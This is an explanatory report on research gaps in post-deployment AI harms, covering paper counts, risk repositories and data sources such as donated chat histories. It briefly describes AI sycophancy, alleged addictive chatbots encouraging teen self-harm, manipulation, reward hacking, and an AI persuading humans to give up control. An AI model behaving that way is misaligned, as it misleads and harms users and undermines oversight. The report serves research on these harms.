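# Under-studied harms of AI systems in use: healthcare, finance, commerce, misinformation, persuasion and addictive design

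## What counts as a harm from AI in use

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now answer health questions, score loan applications, rank job candidates and keep people company, and some of the people they affect get hurt. A post-deployment harm is damage to people or institutions that arises while an AI product is in use, whether or not anyone intended it. Two organisations are usually responsible for such a product: the developer, which builds the underlying model, and the deployer, which puts it to use in an app, clinic, bank or shop. OpenAI is both, because it builds models and runs the chatbot ChatGPT, while a hospital that buys access to one of OpenAI's models is only a deployer.

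In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found few papers on harms in medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and addictive design. This is a research gap, meaning a shortage of published research on an area relative to a stated measure, such as its share of all papers or the harm at stake.

### Who uses chatbots, and for what

In February 2026, a survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, found that about half of American adults (49%) had used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024 (Guskin and Schreier, *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, 2026). About a quarter of adults use chatbots daily, and 4% say they do so almost constantly (Pew Research Center, 2026). Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* reports that 42% of adults use them to search for information and 38% of employed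 adults use them for tasks at work. One in ten adults uses a chatbot for emotional support, as does one in five adults under 30 (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*).

Guskin and Schreier present the 42% figure for searching with chatbots as a share of chatbot users, but Pew's own table gives it as a share of all adults. If 49% of adults use chatbots and 42% of adults search with them, then roughly 86% of users search with them, and about one user in five seeks emotional support. Anyone estimating how often a harm occurs first has to choose whether the denominator is chatbot users or all adults.

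In KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a poll by an American health policy research organisation, 32% of adults had asked a chatbot for health information in the past year. Most wanted quick advice, but some, particularly younger adults, had trouble affording or reaching a doctor. Some people use chatbots to diagnose themselves and others to understand lab results, and nearly all of these users call the information helpful, according to Yam (2026) in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*. That is weak evidence of safety, since a person with a serious illness may find a wrong but reassuring answer helpful. By October, only 8% of adults had asked a chatbot about the 2026 elections, mostly about candidates or issues, as Van Green found in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*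 (2026).

More than 1 billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026); CTV News put the number at 900 million a week in late February. The most common uses are practical guidance, writing and looking for information. In OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, though the sample leaves out people who sent nothing in their first 28 days. These message counts cover only individual accounts and probably underrepresent business use, according to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026). They would not include a conversation with a bank's own assistant built on the same model.

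Exposure is the number of people, conversations or decisions in which a given harm could occur, and the number of users is a rough estimate of it. The harm rate is the number of harms divided by exposure. If one user in 100,000 were seriously harmed in a year, that would be 10,000 people among a billion users, but a researcher who followed 1,000 users for that year would have only about a 1% chance of seeing a single case.

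### From trained model to user

Take an invented but ordinary product: a chat assistant on a pharmacy chain's website that answers customers' questions about medicines.

A developer trains a language model on a large amount of text and then tests it, for example by giving it medical exam questions and counting the right answers. Each question clearly states the facts needed for a good answer, but customers do not write that way. Strauss and colleagues stress that a language model's outputs vary greatly with the prompt and context, so a high exam score is weaker evidence of how well the model will do on anything other than exam questions.

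Next the developer adds safeguards. Further training teaches the model to refuse some requests, and separate filters screen its inputs and outputs. Some of these safeguards are part of the model, while others exist only in the developer's own app.

The pharmacy chain connects to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets its software send text to the developer's model and receive text back without going through the developer's app. Strauss and colleagues point out that much of the app's protection may be missing on this route, which leaves safety to the company that buys access. They found little or no published research on how widely or how well such companies add their own protections. The results of even a careful safety test of the developer's app may therefore not apply to the pharmacy's assistant.

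Then the pharmacy, as deployer, writes standing instructions that tell the model to be friendly, discuss only medicines and keep answers under 60 words. It also connects the model to a store of patient leaflets, and the software fetches relevant passages from it for each question (retrieval-augmented generation). Either choice can cause harm without any change to the model. The word limit may lead the model to leave out a warning. If the store holds an outdated leaflet, the model may pass on an outdated dose even though it would have given the right one from its training.

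A customer asks a pharmacy's AI assistant "how many paracetamol can i take" without mentioning her liver disease or the cold remedy she took at lunch. Another customer asks about a dose for a toddler, though the pharmacy set the assistant up for adults. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) distinguishes a system's intended use from its unintended uses and foreseeable misuses, and urges people managing its risks to consider all of them. It adds that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

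Testing before release is still useful. The pharmacy could try out the finished assistant on actors playing customers, and would probably catch the old leaflet and the missing warning. But it would not learn who will use the assistant, how often, what they will leave out and what they will do with the answers. Audits before release may also fail to prevent every incident, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), partly because new capabilities can emerge unexpectedly after deployment and partly because companies can use one general-purpose model in so many fields. The best evidence on what happens after launch usually comes from usage logs (also called telemetry), the records a company keeps of prompts, answers, sessions and system actions in its live products.

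### Which damage counts

A model failure in testing is not yet a harm. If the developer's testers find that the model doubles the dose of a drug, nobody has taken that dose. The failure becomes a harm when a customer acts on the wrong dose. A product can also harm people when its model makes no mistake.

Deliberate misuse needs separate treatment because it requires a different remedy. If a fraudster uses a pharmacy's AI assistant to draft fake refund notices and then empties customers' bank accounts, that is a post-deployment harm, because the definition includes intended damage. But preventing it means stopping the fraudster, and better medical answers would not help. Strauss and colleagues complain that companies' risk disclosures focus almost exclusively on malicious use and ignore ordinary commercial uses that may do equivalent harm. Counting harms from misuse and ordinary use together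 can make a product look safer or more dangerous than it is for people who use it as intended.

Harms that would have happened anyway are the hardest to distinguish from harms caused by the AI system. For example, a customer might ask the assistant for the correct dose of a medicine, take it, and have a rare allergic reaction. She would have had the same reaction if she had taken the same dose after reading the leaflet. The relevant comparison is with the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same people without the AI system. This comparison can also count in the product's favour. If the assistant talks a customer out of an overdose, she files no complaint and the case does not appear in any list of harms.

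These distinctions conflict when a chatbot gives a medical answer that an examiner would mark correct but the user misapplies. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot tells a healthy adult to take no more than 4 grams of paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) in 24 hours, counting every product that contains it. He counts his tablets but forgets that his cold remedy also contains paracetamol, and he damages his liver.

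If many customers make the same mistake after reading the assistant's advice, the wording is a hazard even if it is accurate. One can argue that this is the customer's error and not a harm from AI, since people misread leaflets too, and a standard that blames a product for every misunderstanding would condemn all written advice. But the pharmacy chose to offer a conversation, in which the assistant could have asked what else the customer was taking, as a pharmacist would.

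Much of this dispute is about fault, but counting harms does not require settling who was at fault. The liver damage followed from use of the product, so it belongs on the list of cases to examine. How much of it to attribute to the assistant depends on the comparison. If 3 in 1,000 customers overdose after asking the assistant, and 2 in 1,000 similar customers do so after reading the leaflet, the assistant accounts for about 1 overdose per 1,000 customers. If the leaflet's figure were 5 in 1,000, the assistant would be preventing overdoses, including among people who misread it. A test of the model alone would mark the answer correct in both situations.

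### Three settings and three effects

Healthcare, finance and commerce are settings in which deployers use AI, while misinformation, persuasion and addictive design can affect users in any setting. The examples that follow are illustrations, except for the lawsuits over addictive design.

In healthcare, a chatbot tells someone with early signs of a stroke to lie down and wait until morning. In finance, a lender's scoring model turns down a woman who would have repaid, and she borrows elsewhere at twice the interest rate. Commercial uses include hiring, advertising and pricing. In hiring, a program ranks a man's application lower because of his name. He will probably never find out, so researchers use audit studies, in which they send a system matched inputs that differ in one feature, such as the applicant's name, and compare the outputs.

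Misinformation is false or misleading content. It becomes disinformation when someone spreads it with intent to deceive. If a chatbot tells a voter the wrong closing time for the polls and she arrives too late to vote, misinformation has harmed her, even though nobody intended to deceive her.

Persuasion means changing beliefs or behaviour through communication, and is not wrong in itself. Manipulation changes them by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice, can have the same result less obviously. For example, a man who half wants to give up his blood-pressure tablets might ask a chatbot a series of leading questions and stop taking the tablets after it agrees with each one. Researchers often study persuasion through forced exposure, in which participants have to see or use something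 they might otherwise have ignored. Only 8% of American adults ask chatbots about the elections, so an experiment that makes every participant discuss a candidate with one measures the effect such a conversation can have, but not how much chatbots affect the electorate.

Addictive design covers product features that prolong or intensify use beyond what users would choose on reflection. The cases so far are allegations. Strauss and colleagues describe lawsuits against Character.ai, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, over "addictive-by-design" bots that allegedly encouraged self-harm among teenagers who had formed romantic relationships with them. Heavy use alone would not meet the definition, so someone who talks to a chatbot every evening and is glad of it on reflection is not a victim of addictive design.

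Some of the six areas are settings and others are effects, so one event can belong to two areas. The case of the man who stopped taking his tablets belongs to both healthcare and persuasion. If a chatbot invents the interest rate on a savings account and a saver loses money as a result, that case belongs to both finance and misinformation. Adding up the harms across the six areas would count both people twice.

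### Risks before and after deployment

The AI Risk Repository, a database from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is the fullest public attempt to sort AI risks by when they occur. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, it holds more than 1,700 risks from 74 published frameworks. Its causal taxonomy classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether the risk occurs before or after deployment.

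*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) had 1,612 risks from 65 frameworks in its 2025 version. It classifies 62% of them as occurring after deployment and 13% before, while 25% have no clearly specified time. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) has since added about 200 risk categories. Even if none of these concerned deployed systems, the post-deployment share would still be above half.

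The 62% is a share of the risks listed in frameworks, not a measure of how much harm occurs. A rare danger can have as many entries as a daily one. The label also doesn't show where the remedy lies. For example, biased training data enters a hiring model before release but hurts applicants afterwards.

Reported events are even more concentrated after deployment. The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to classify entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures and harms drawn mostly from news stories. The model labeled almost all of them post-deployment and only 2% pre-deployment. This is close to inevitable, since journalists seldom hear about faults that developers catch before launch.

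The repository also sorts risks into seven domains, which only partly match the six areas. Misinformation has its own domain, with 4% of the risks in the 2025 version. Addictive design fits best under overreliance, within the human-computer interaction domain, and manipulation appears under both fraud and dangerous capabilities. Healthcare and finance have no domain because the taxonomy sorts by type of risk, not by setting. Someone looking for harms to borrowers would have to collect them from the entries on discrimination, privacy and fraud.

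## Measuring how much research each area gets, and why some get little

To show that an area is under-studied, researchers have to count papers, and the result depends heavily on how they count. They first have to decide where to look. Collecting everything that certain institutions publish lets them compare companies with universities, while collecting everything that certain conferences accept shows what one research community thinks is worth publishing. They also have to decide what belongs to the field, since a paper on whether a hospital's chatbot invents facts might count as safety research, ethics research, medical research or all of these.

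Someone then has to sort the papers by topic. A keyword search takes little effort and is easy to repeat, but "alignment" can mean lining up two images, and "bias" can be a statistical term unrelated to prejudice. A language model is better at using context, though its mistakes are harder to trace. The count also has to be compared with something. Ten papers on dependence on chatbots are a tiny share of all AI research, a larger share of AI safety research, and perhaps plenty if chatbots make hardly anyone dependent.

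### Counting papers from eleven institutions

Strauss and colleagues counted papers by institution, covering five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington) from January 2020 to March 2025. Most of the papers came from OpenAlex, an open research database, where they searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "language model", "GPT" and "transformer". OpenAlex has no papers from Anthropic, so they added research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own websites. The total was 9,439 papers on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content.

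To find the papers on safety and reliability, they searched for words such as "risk", "fairness" and "robustness", and about half the papers contained at least one. A language model then checked the matches and rejected roughly two-thirds of them. That left 1,178 papers, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies.

Many AI papers have dozens of authors at several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues split the credit. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half a paper. Counted this way, the universities have 3,578 generative AI papers and the companies 1,527.

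A separate keyword search of the titles and abstracts covered eight subjects. The table gives the number of papers found on each subject and their share of all generative AI papers. The last column gives the proportion of each subject's papers that also count as safety and reliability research.

| Subject | University papers | Share of 3,578 | Company papers | Share of 1,527 | Also on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
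| Medicine | 53 | 1.5% | 9 | 0.6% | 26% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 1.5% | 8 | 0.5% | 38% |
| Finance | 36 | 1.0% | 9 | 0.6% | 18% |
| Accuracy | 28 | 0.8% | 24 | 1.6% | 55% |
| Behaviour (persuasion, sycophancy, addictiveness) | 16 | 0.4% | 6 | 0.4% | 38% |
| Commerce (advertising, marketing, hiring) | 16 | 0.4% | 5 | 0.3% | 28% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 0.4% | 7 | 0.5% | 85% |
| Copyright | 3 | 0.1% | 2 | 0.1% | 94% |

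Medicine accounts for 9 of the companies' 1,527 papers (0.6%) and 53 of the universities' 3,578 (1.5%), so its share of university papers is about two and a half times its share of company papers. Across all eight subjects, Strauss and colleagues counted 217 university papers (6%) and 67 company papers (4%). They found no papers on addiction or on relationships between users and chatbots.

### How far to trust the count

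The 4% and 6% are easy to misread. The 4% is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers, including ones on making models faster or cheaper, which nobody would expect to discuss patients or voters. The research team's own summary, the AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), treats it as a share of safety research when it says that 96% of the companies' "safety" output stops at concerns that arise before release.

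The share of safety papers on these subjects is a fairer test of what safety researchers neglect. With the credit split, 693 papers are on safety and reliability. Multiplying each subject's paper count by its figure in the last column and adding the results gives about 114 of those papers, or 16%. The true figure is probably a little lower, because one paper can match two subjects. For medicine, finance, commerce, misinformation and behaviour alone, the sum is about 62 papers, or 9%.

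The keyword searches can miss relevant papers and include irrelevant ones. For medicine, Strauss and colleagues searched only for "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician". They would have missed a paper on chatbots that give patients the wrong dose if its abstract mentioned patients and doctors but none of those terms. Their behaviour list includes "addictive" but not "addiction". It also includes "reward hacking", in which a model exploits flaws in how its training is scored, but this need not involve a user. A paper can also count as medical without studying a product in use, for example if it tests a model on old hospital records before release.

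Some of the figures are inconsistent. The text lists 57 university papers on medicine but the table lists 53, and the columns add up to 220 and 70 instead of 217 and 67. Papers that match two subjects could explain the differences in the totals, but not the one in the medical figure. The unadjusted figures for "all generative AI" add up to 8,261 papers, exactly 1,178 short of 9,439, evidently because they leave out the safety papers. Strauss and colleagues keep the totals of 9,439 and 1,178 in their 2026 version for the journal *IEEE Access*.

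A more serious problem is that the count leaves out research from outside the eleven institutions. OpenAlex covers medical journals, so a Stanford doctor's paper on language models could count, but a trial at a Danish hospital could not. Nor could work by an economist in Chicago who studies lending or a communication researcher in Amsterdam who studies election rumours. The search terms also all concern generative AI, so they exclude most research on the older scoring models that lenders and hospitals use.

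The count therefore shows that some of the most influential AI companies publish very little about medical harm from AI, but not that the world knows little about it. Even if the keywords missed two out of every three medical papers, the companies would have only 27, which is less than 2% of their output. The count also shows that companies devote a smaller share of their papers than universities do to medicine, misinformation and finance, the same share (0.4%) to behaviour, and a larger share to accuracy.

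### Two counts of conference papers

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) examined whether AI safety research deals with harm to Black people. They had a language model classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025, drawn from seven conferences on machine learning and language processing and three on the ethics of AI. The model classified 2,182 papers as safety and 4,226 as ethics. Safety's share of accepted papers grew from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when it overtook ethics.

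Silva and Oduro also recorded what kind of evidence each paper used, which a search by subject cannot show. About 94% of the safety papers relied on automated metrics, which are scores calculated by a computer, such as the percentage of harmful requests a model refuses. Only 0.8% of the safety papers, or about 17 in six years, used evidence from deployed systems. The share was higher among the ethics papers, which take harm to people as their subject, but it was still only 4.8%, or about 200 papers.

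Silva and Oduro deliberately define safety narrowly, as work on highly capable systems that might escape control, help someone build a weapon or cause some other catastrophe. They chose these risks because they trigger action under leading developers' own safety policies. They mostly class discrimination and loss of privacy as ethics. As these definitions would suggest, only 11% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, against 78% of ethics papers. Silva and Oduro accept that part of their result on race follows from their definitions, so they also looked at measures that do not depend on the label. For example, eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities.

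The measured share of safety research depends heavily on how safety is defined. Silva and Oduro compared their labels with an earlier classification by Roytburg and Miller, who count robustness and explainability as safety. Of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller classified as safety, only 27% were safety papers under Silva and Oduro's labels. A share of "safety research" quoted without a definition could be wrong by a factor of three or four.

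The finding about evidence depends less on how papers are divided between safety and ethics, because only about 3% of the two groups combined draw on deployed systems. Silva and Oduro checked many of their labels with a second model and had a human reader settle the disagreements, but they report no such check for the type of evidence. The 0.8% figure may well be wrong, but the error would have to be very large to change the conclusion that few papers draw on deployed systems.

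In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences by keyword for papers on one kind of harm, threats to users' thinking and mental health. They found 10 among roughly 18,000 papers in 2025, which is 0.06% of all the papers and about 0.5% of the 2,000 or so on AI safety. Across 2022 to 2025, they found two papers on addiction and none on deskilling, the loss of skills through relying on AI. One, from 2023, is about learning when to suggest that users take a break. The other, from 2025, is a position paper in favour of regulation.

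The researchers had too many papers to check the matches by hand, and they say they care more about the trend than the exact numbers. They also searched the technical documents that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek published with their models. Discrimination, illegal content and cyberattacks came up regularly, but addiction and deskilling hardly came up at all.

*Brainrot* itself shows that conference counts miss some of the research on these harms. Chalkidis and Søgaard discuss surveys on AI addiction from a marketing journal and a technology journal, and a study in a *Lancet* journal of doctors who performed worse after getting used to AI assistance. Their count excludes this work because none of it appeared at the conferences they searched. Researchers are studying these harms, but they largely publish in different venues from the people who build the models.

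### Why some areas get little

Strauss and colleagues attribute the neglect to commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk, meaning human extinction or something comparably final. Chalkidis and Søgaard propose five factors: companies work on what the law requires, they work on what makes their products attractive, some harms are easier to identify than others, researchers prefer problems that promise quick progress, and industry has captured academic research. In a footnote they call the list "heavily based on our perception". Neither paper tests one explanation against another, but the counts allow some rough checks.

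The most intuitive explanation for why some harms get little research is commercial. A company that published evidence of its chatbot harming people would give plaintiffs something to use in court. In spring 2025, users complained that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model had made it agree with whatever they wrote. OpenAI later admitted that none of its deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. The episode is consistent with two explanations. The AI Disclosures Project blames the race for market share, while the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks it was an honest technical mistake, because OpenAI cares more about useful output than about keeping people engaged.

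The table provides slightly better evidence. Companies devote about twice as large a share of their output to accuracy as universities do, and it is the only subject where the companies' share is clearly larger. Invented facts are also the fault that paying customers are most likely to notice. But universities, which do not sell chatbots, reach only 6%, compared with 4% for companies. If the profit motive were the main cause, the gap should be much wider.

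Chalkidis and Søgaard argue that universities follow industry, because companies have the money and computing power and hire away the talent. The companies' 1,527 papers have about 120,000 citations, while the universities' 3,578 papers have about 79,000, so industry does have influence. But Strauss and colleagues found "surprisingly little co-authorship" between companies and universities, and academics may cite company papers simply because companies built the models that everyone studies. It is reasonable to think that industry steers academic research, but this is still a judgement.

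Concern with extreme risks seems to explain less of this neglect than one might expect. Strauss and colleagues argue that it leads researchers to treat the model as the source of danger and overlook the product around it. But Silva and Oduro found that only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were about controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Nearly three-quarters were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) and alignment training. Both people worried about extinction and companies that want to sell a well-behaved chatbot do this kind of work.

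Ethics research rose from 318 papers in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025 and stayed between 5% and 7% of the total, so the growth of safety research did not displace it. However, its share fell to 4.2% at the seven conferences outside the ethics field. The conference figures omit preprints and company reports, where much of the work on catastrophic risk appears, so they understate how many people work on catastrophic risk.

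Ease of measurement is the strongest explanation for why some areas get little research. A researcher can run an automated test on every new model without recruiting participants. Addiction does not show in any one answer, so researchers have to follow people across many conversations to study it. This difference would explain why universities neglect the same subjects as companies, and it fits the finding that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics. Outside researchers also lack access to usage logs, which Strauss and colleagues want companies to provide. Still, some harms are hard to measure partly because researchers have neglected them. Chalkidis and Søgaard point out that toxic language became much easier to detect after researchers took an early interest in it and built datasets and benchmarks.

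Regulation explains less of the difference between areas, because medicine, lending and hiring are among the most heavily regulated activities and also get few papers. Companies may do the research to satisfy regulators and never publish it. Regulation fits other areas better, since companies have to keep illegal content and discrimination out of their products, while few laws mention addiction to AI. China could provide a test, since its authorities announced rules in 2026 on mental health and time spent using humanlike AI services. If regulation drives research, Chinese developers should soon be publishing more on dependence than American ones.

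### Is the neglect a mistake?

An area can get little research and deserve no more. Some of the best-known people in AI think that the present order of priorities is roughly right. Silva and Oduro quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, who considers the prospect of machines replacing us as "the apex intelligence" a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Put as strongly as possible, the argument goes like this:

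1. There is a real chance that AI will cause a catastrophe.
2. A catastrophe would be so much worse than today's harms, and so much harder to undo, that even a small chance of one outweighs them.
3. Research can lower that chance.
4. Research on today's harms takes people, money and attention away from that work.
5. So researchers should put catastrophic risks first, even if everyday harms get little study.

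Estimates of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe are still a matter of opinion, but many experts have now given theirs. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method. Over three rounds, the experts gave anonymous ratings with reasons, read each other's responses and could revise their own. They thought that if governments and companies carried on as before, 18 of the 24 types of risk in MIT's AI Risk Repository each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. They put the chance at about 21% for dangerous capabilities and for AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks.

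Saeri and colleagues warn that these numbers summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. The experts rated only risks within their own expertise, and people may specialise in dangers they already take seriously. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to society, so a long wave of AI-assisted fraud could qualify on financial losses alone. Forecasters in an earlier tournament put the chance of extinction this century at roughly 3%.

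A 3% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 240 million expected deaths. Nobody has measured the present toll of AI in use, but nothing suggests it is anywhere near that high. Extinction would also leave nobody to learn from the mistake, whereas a bank can fix a bad lending model and compensate the people it turned down. Strauss and colleagues compare such reasoning with Pascal's wager, in which an infinite stake outweighs any probability, however tiny. The comparison does little damage here, because 3% is not a tiny probability.

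Silva and Oduro object to the scale itself and question who decides what counts as a catastrophe. They argue that slavery and colonialism were catastrophic for Black people, that their effects continue, and that a field that classifies such harm as "bias" is defining catastrophe by who suffers rather than by how much they suffer. This is a good objection to any list of catastrophes that includes a $100 billion loss but leaves out lasting damage to a whole population. The objection is weaker when the catastrophe is extinction, which would kill the people they want to protect along with everyone else.

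It also matters whether research can lower the chance of a disaster. People trying to prevent a disaster that has never happened get little feedback on their work. Studying products in use is one of the few ways to find out whether safeguards work outside the laboratory, and it covers some of the same subjects as research on disasters. Strauss and colleagues note that companies list persuasion and misinformation among their highest risks. A study of whether a deployed chatbot manipulates its users would help both people worried about lonely teenagers and people worried about an AI system persuading humans to give up control of it.

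Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) make a similar case in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They compared 1,775 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety and found that both fields worry about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. They propose joint work on these shared problems, which they call critical bridging, without expecting the two communities to merge or agree on values. Such work is rare so far. They had a language model score how far each paper engages with the other field and combines ideas from both, and classed 95.4% as disengaged. Only 59 papers counted as bridging, and 32 set out to discredit the other field.

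The 95.4% figure sounds worse than it is, because a paper gets the lowest score for engagement if it never mentions the other field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the dispute, but someone who tests a loan model for racial bias has no particular reason to discuss rogue AI. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also concede that separate communities may be worth keeping, since forcing them together could dilute both lines of work.

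The claim that one kind of research takes resources from the other is the weakest part of the argument, at least when the resource is researchers' time. Safety and ethics together make up 9% of the conference papers that Silva and Oduro examined. If the field wants more studies of deployed systems, it could draw researchers from the other 91%, most of which have nothing to do with either kind of harm, without taking anyone away from work on biological weapons.

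Attention is scarcer inside companies, where managers can prepare for only so many things before a launch. The safety policies of leading developers set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the company has to act when a model crosses one. According to Silva and Oduro, most of these policies have no such threshold for discrimination, with Nvidia's and Cohere's as exceptions. Inside companies, then, putting catastrophe first probably does push other harms down the list.

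The status quo would be a sensible division of labour if the institutions that handle everyday harm could see the data they need. Medical journals, financial regulators and courts already deal with such harm, whereas hardly anyone outside the AI companies is in a position to study catastrophic risk from the most advanced models. I think this is the best defence of the status quo, but it fails because the companies hold the usage logs. A hospital can follow its own patients, for example, but it cannot find out how many people asked a chatbot about chest pain last month and what it told them.

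Even if the whole argument is right, the neglected areas do not all warrant the same treatment. In the expert survey by Saeri and colleagues, false or misleading information ranked fifth of 24 risks for severity, at 3.44 on a scale of 1 to 5, just below the top three at 3.49. The experts also named finance, along with information and national security, as one of the most vulnerable sectors, mainly because of fraud and insecure or faulty AI systems. (The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the survey and reviewed its design but, according to the authors, had no influence on the results.) The experts rated health care as highly vulnerable to privacy loss, discrimination and unsafe reliance on AI.

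Overreliance and unsafe use, the category closest to addictive design, ranked only 20th for severity but eighth when all the experts picked the three risks that worried them most. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the severity scale may miss something experts care about, or that the experts may be swayed by prominent risks outside their own fields. Anyone who ranks risks purely by their potential for catastrophe should therefore want far more research on false information and finance than the companies publish, but could without contradiction leave addictive design near the bottom.

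## Getting data on AI systems in use

Companies hold the usage logs, and outside researchers need the company's consent or a law that requires access to see them. Without access, researchers can use company reports, public collections of chats, conversations that users donate, and tests of the live product.

### Company reports

Company reports are free to read and can describe millions of real conversations, but the company chooses which questions they answer. Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, concedes that the analyses AI companies publish often don't answer researchers' questions. A chart of how many people use a chatbot for writing doesn't help someone who wants to know how often it gives a wrong drug dose. Readers also can't check the chart against the conversations.

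Reports can also leave out whole groups of users. Strauss and colleagues criticise Anthropic's log-analysis tool because it covers people who use the company's own app but not businesses that reach its models through the API. The tool would therefore miss the pharmacy's assistant.

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to publish assessments of the risks they create, together with audits. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe these documents as long, legalistic and hard to understand. Their outlet, Tech Policy Press, has built a free library that lets an AI assistant search the documents and give page references. But the companies write the assessments and choose their own auditors, as Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) points out in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU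 Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*.

### Public chat collections

WildChat is a public collection of about 4.7 million conversations between people and a chatbot. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's models but outside ChatGPT, and its users knew that others would see what they wrote. Because anyone can read the conversations, other people can check a researcher's judgment that an answer was dangerous.

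*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) found that about 95% of WildChat's 2.6 million users had a single conversation. Only 837 users, or about one in 3,000, had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. WildChat is therefore a poor source on dependence, or on any harm that builds up over weeks. People who know that strangers may read their conversations also have a reason not to write about debts or suicidal thoughts. ShareGPT, an older collection, has a different bias because its users chose which conversations to share.

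### Conversations donated by users

Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, people can demand a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. A ChatGPT user can request their data, including past conversations, from OpenAI and then upload it to a researcher's website, so the researcher needs the user's consent but not OpenAI's.

Karnam and colleagues collected the ChatGPT histories of 300 people in this way. They recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Each participant could earn up to $12, including $5 for the conversations, so the payments totaled at most $3,600 plus any fees. About half the participants lived in the United States, where the GDPR does not normally apply, so the method presumably also relied on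 OpenAI letting Americans download their histories.

The table compares the donated histories with WildChat and with a random sample of 300 of WildChat's 837 frequent users. A turn is one user message and its reply.

| | WildChat, all users | WildChat, 300 frequent users | Donated histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 2.6 million | 300 | 300 |
| Conversations | 4.7 million | 125,000 | 138,000 |
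| Turns per conversation | 1.7 | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| Days active, on average | 2 | 333 | 714 |

Karnam and colleagues had almost two years of conversation history per person, so they could track how people's habits changed. The share of conversations in which the user took up at least one of the model's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50% after OpenAI released GPT-4o. Health was the most common topic, at 10% of conversations, followed by finance.

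The definition of steering behind that rise is broad, so the rise may be less alarming than it sounds. If the model ends a reply by asking for more information and the user provides it, the conversation counts as steered. A medical assistant that asked what else the customer was taking would raise the figure. Karnam and colleagues also used GPT-4o to label the conversations, and on a sample of 50 it agreed with human judges about steering 75% of the time.

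Researchers can also link donated conversations to other data about the same person. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the donated ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with records of when each worker did each paid study. They found that 68% had used ChatGPT to help with a study at least once. In a separate survey, only 11% of workers asked directly said they had ever used AI this way.

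All the donors used ChatGPT at least weekly, compared with about 63% of the surveyed workers. If the donors are typical of weekly users, at least 43% of workers must have done it, even if nobody else had. An anonymous version of the question gave 14%, so many people may have forgotten rather than lied. Either way, surveys can badly understate what people do with chatbots. With consent, researchers could match chats with medical or bank records in the same way, to find out what happened after people got advice.

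The main weakness of donated data is that donors choose to donate. Of the 2,884 people eligible for the project that first collected these histories, 767 (27%) completed it and donated theirs. When Sehgal and colleagues later asked those 767 for their Prolific records, 425 agreed, and they had used ChatGPT about as much as the rest. This is only mildly reassuring, because everyone in the comparison had already donated once.

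Donors may differ from other users in ways that matter for studying harm. In the 300-person study, 61% were men and only four people were 65 or older. Someone who told a chatbot about an overdose has more reason than most to keep the history private, and someone who died after bad advice cannot donate, so the worst cases would be missing from the data. But the study required at least 100 conversations, so it probably exaggerates how attached the average user is. Donated histories can also miss part of a person's chatbot use, since 76.5% of the 408 workers used another AI service more than once a month.

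### Automated test accounts

Researchers can also open accounts on a live product and use software to send scripted questions and record the answers. This suits audit studies because the researcher controls every word of the input. The method tests the product with the deployer's instructions and filters in place, and it doesn't require the company's cooperation. It does not show how many users ask such questions or what they do with the answers.

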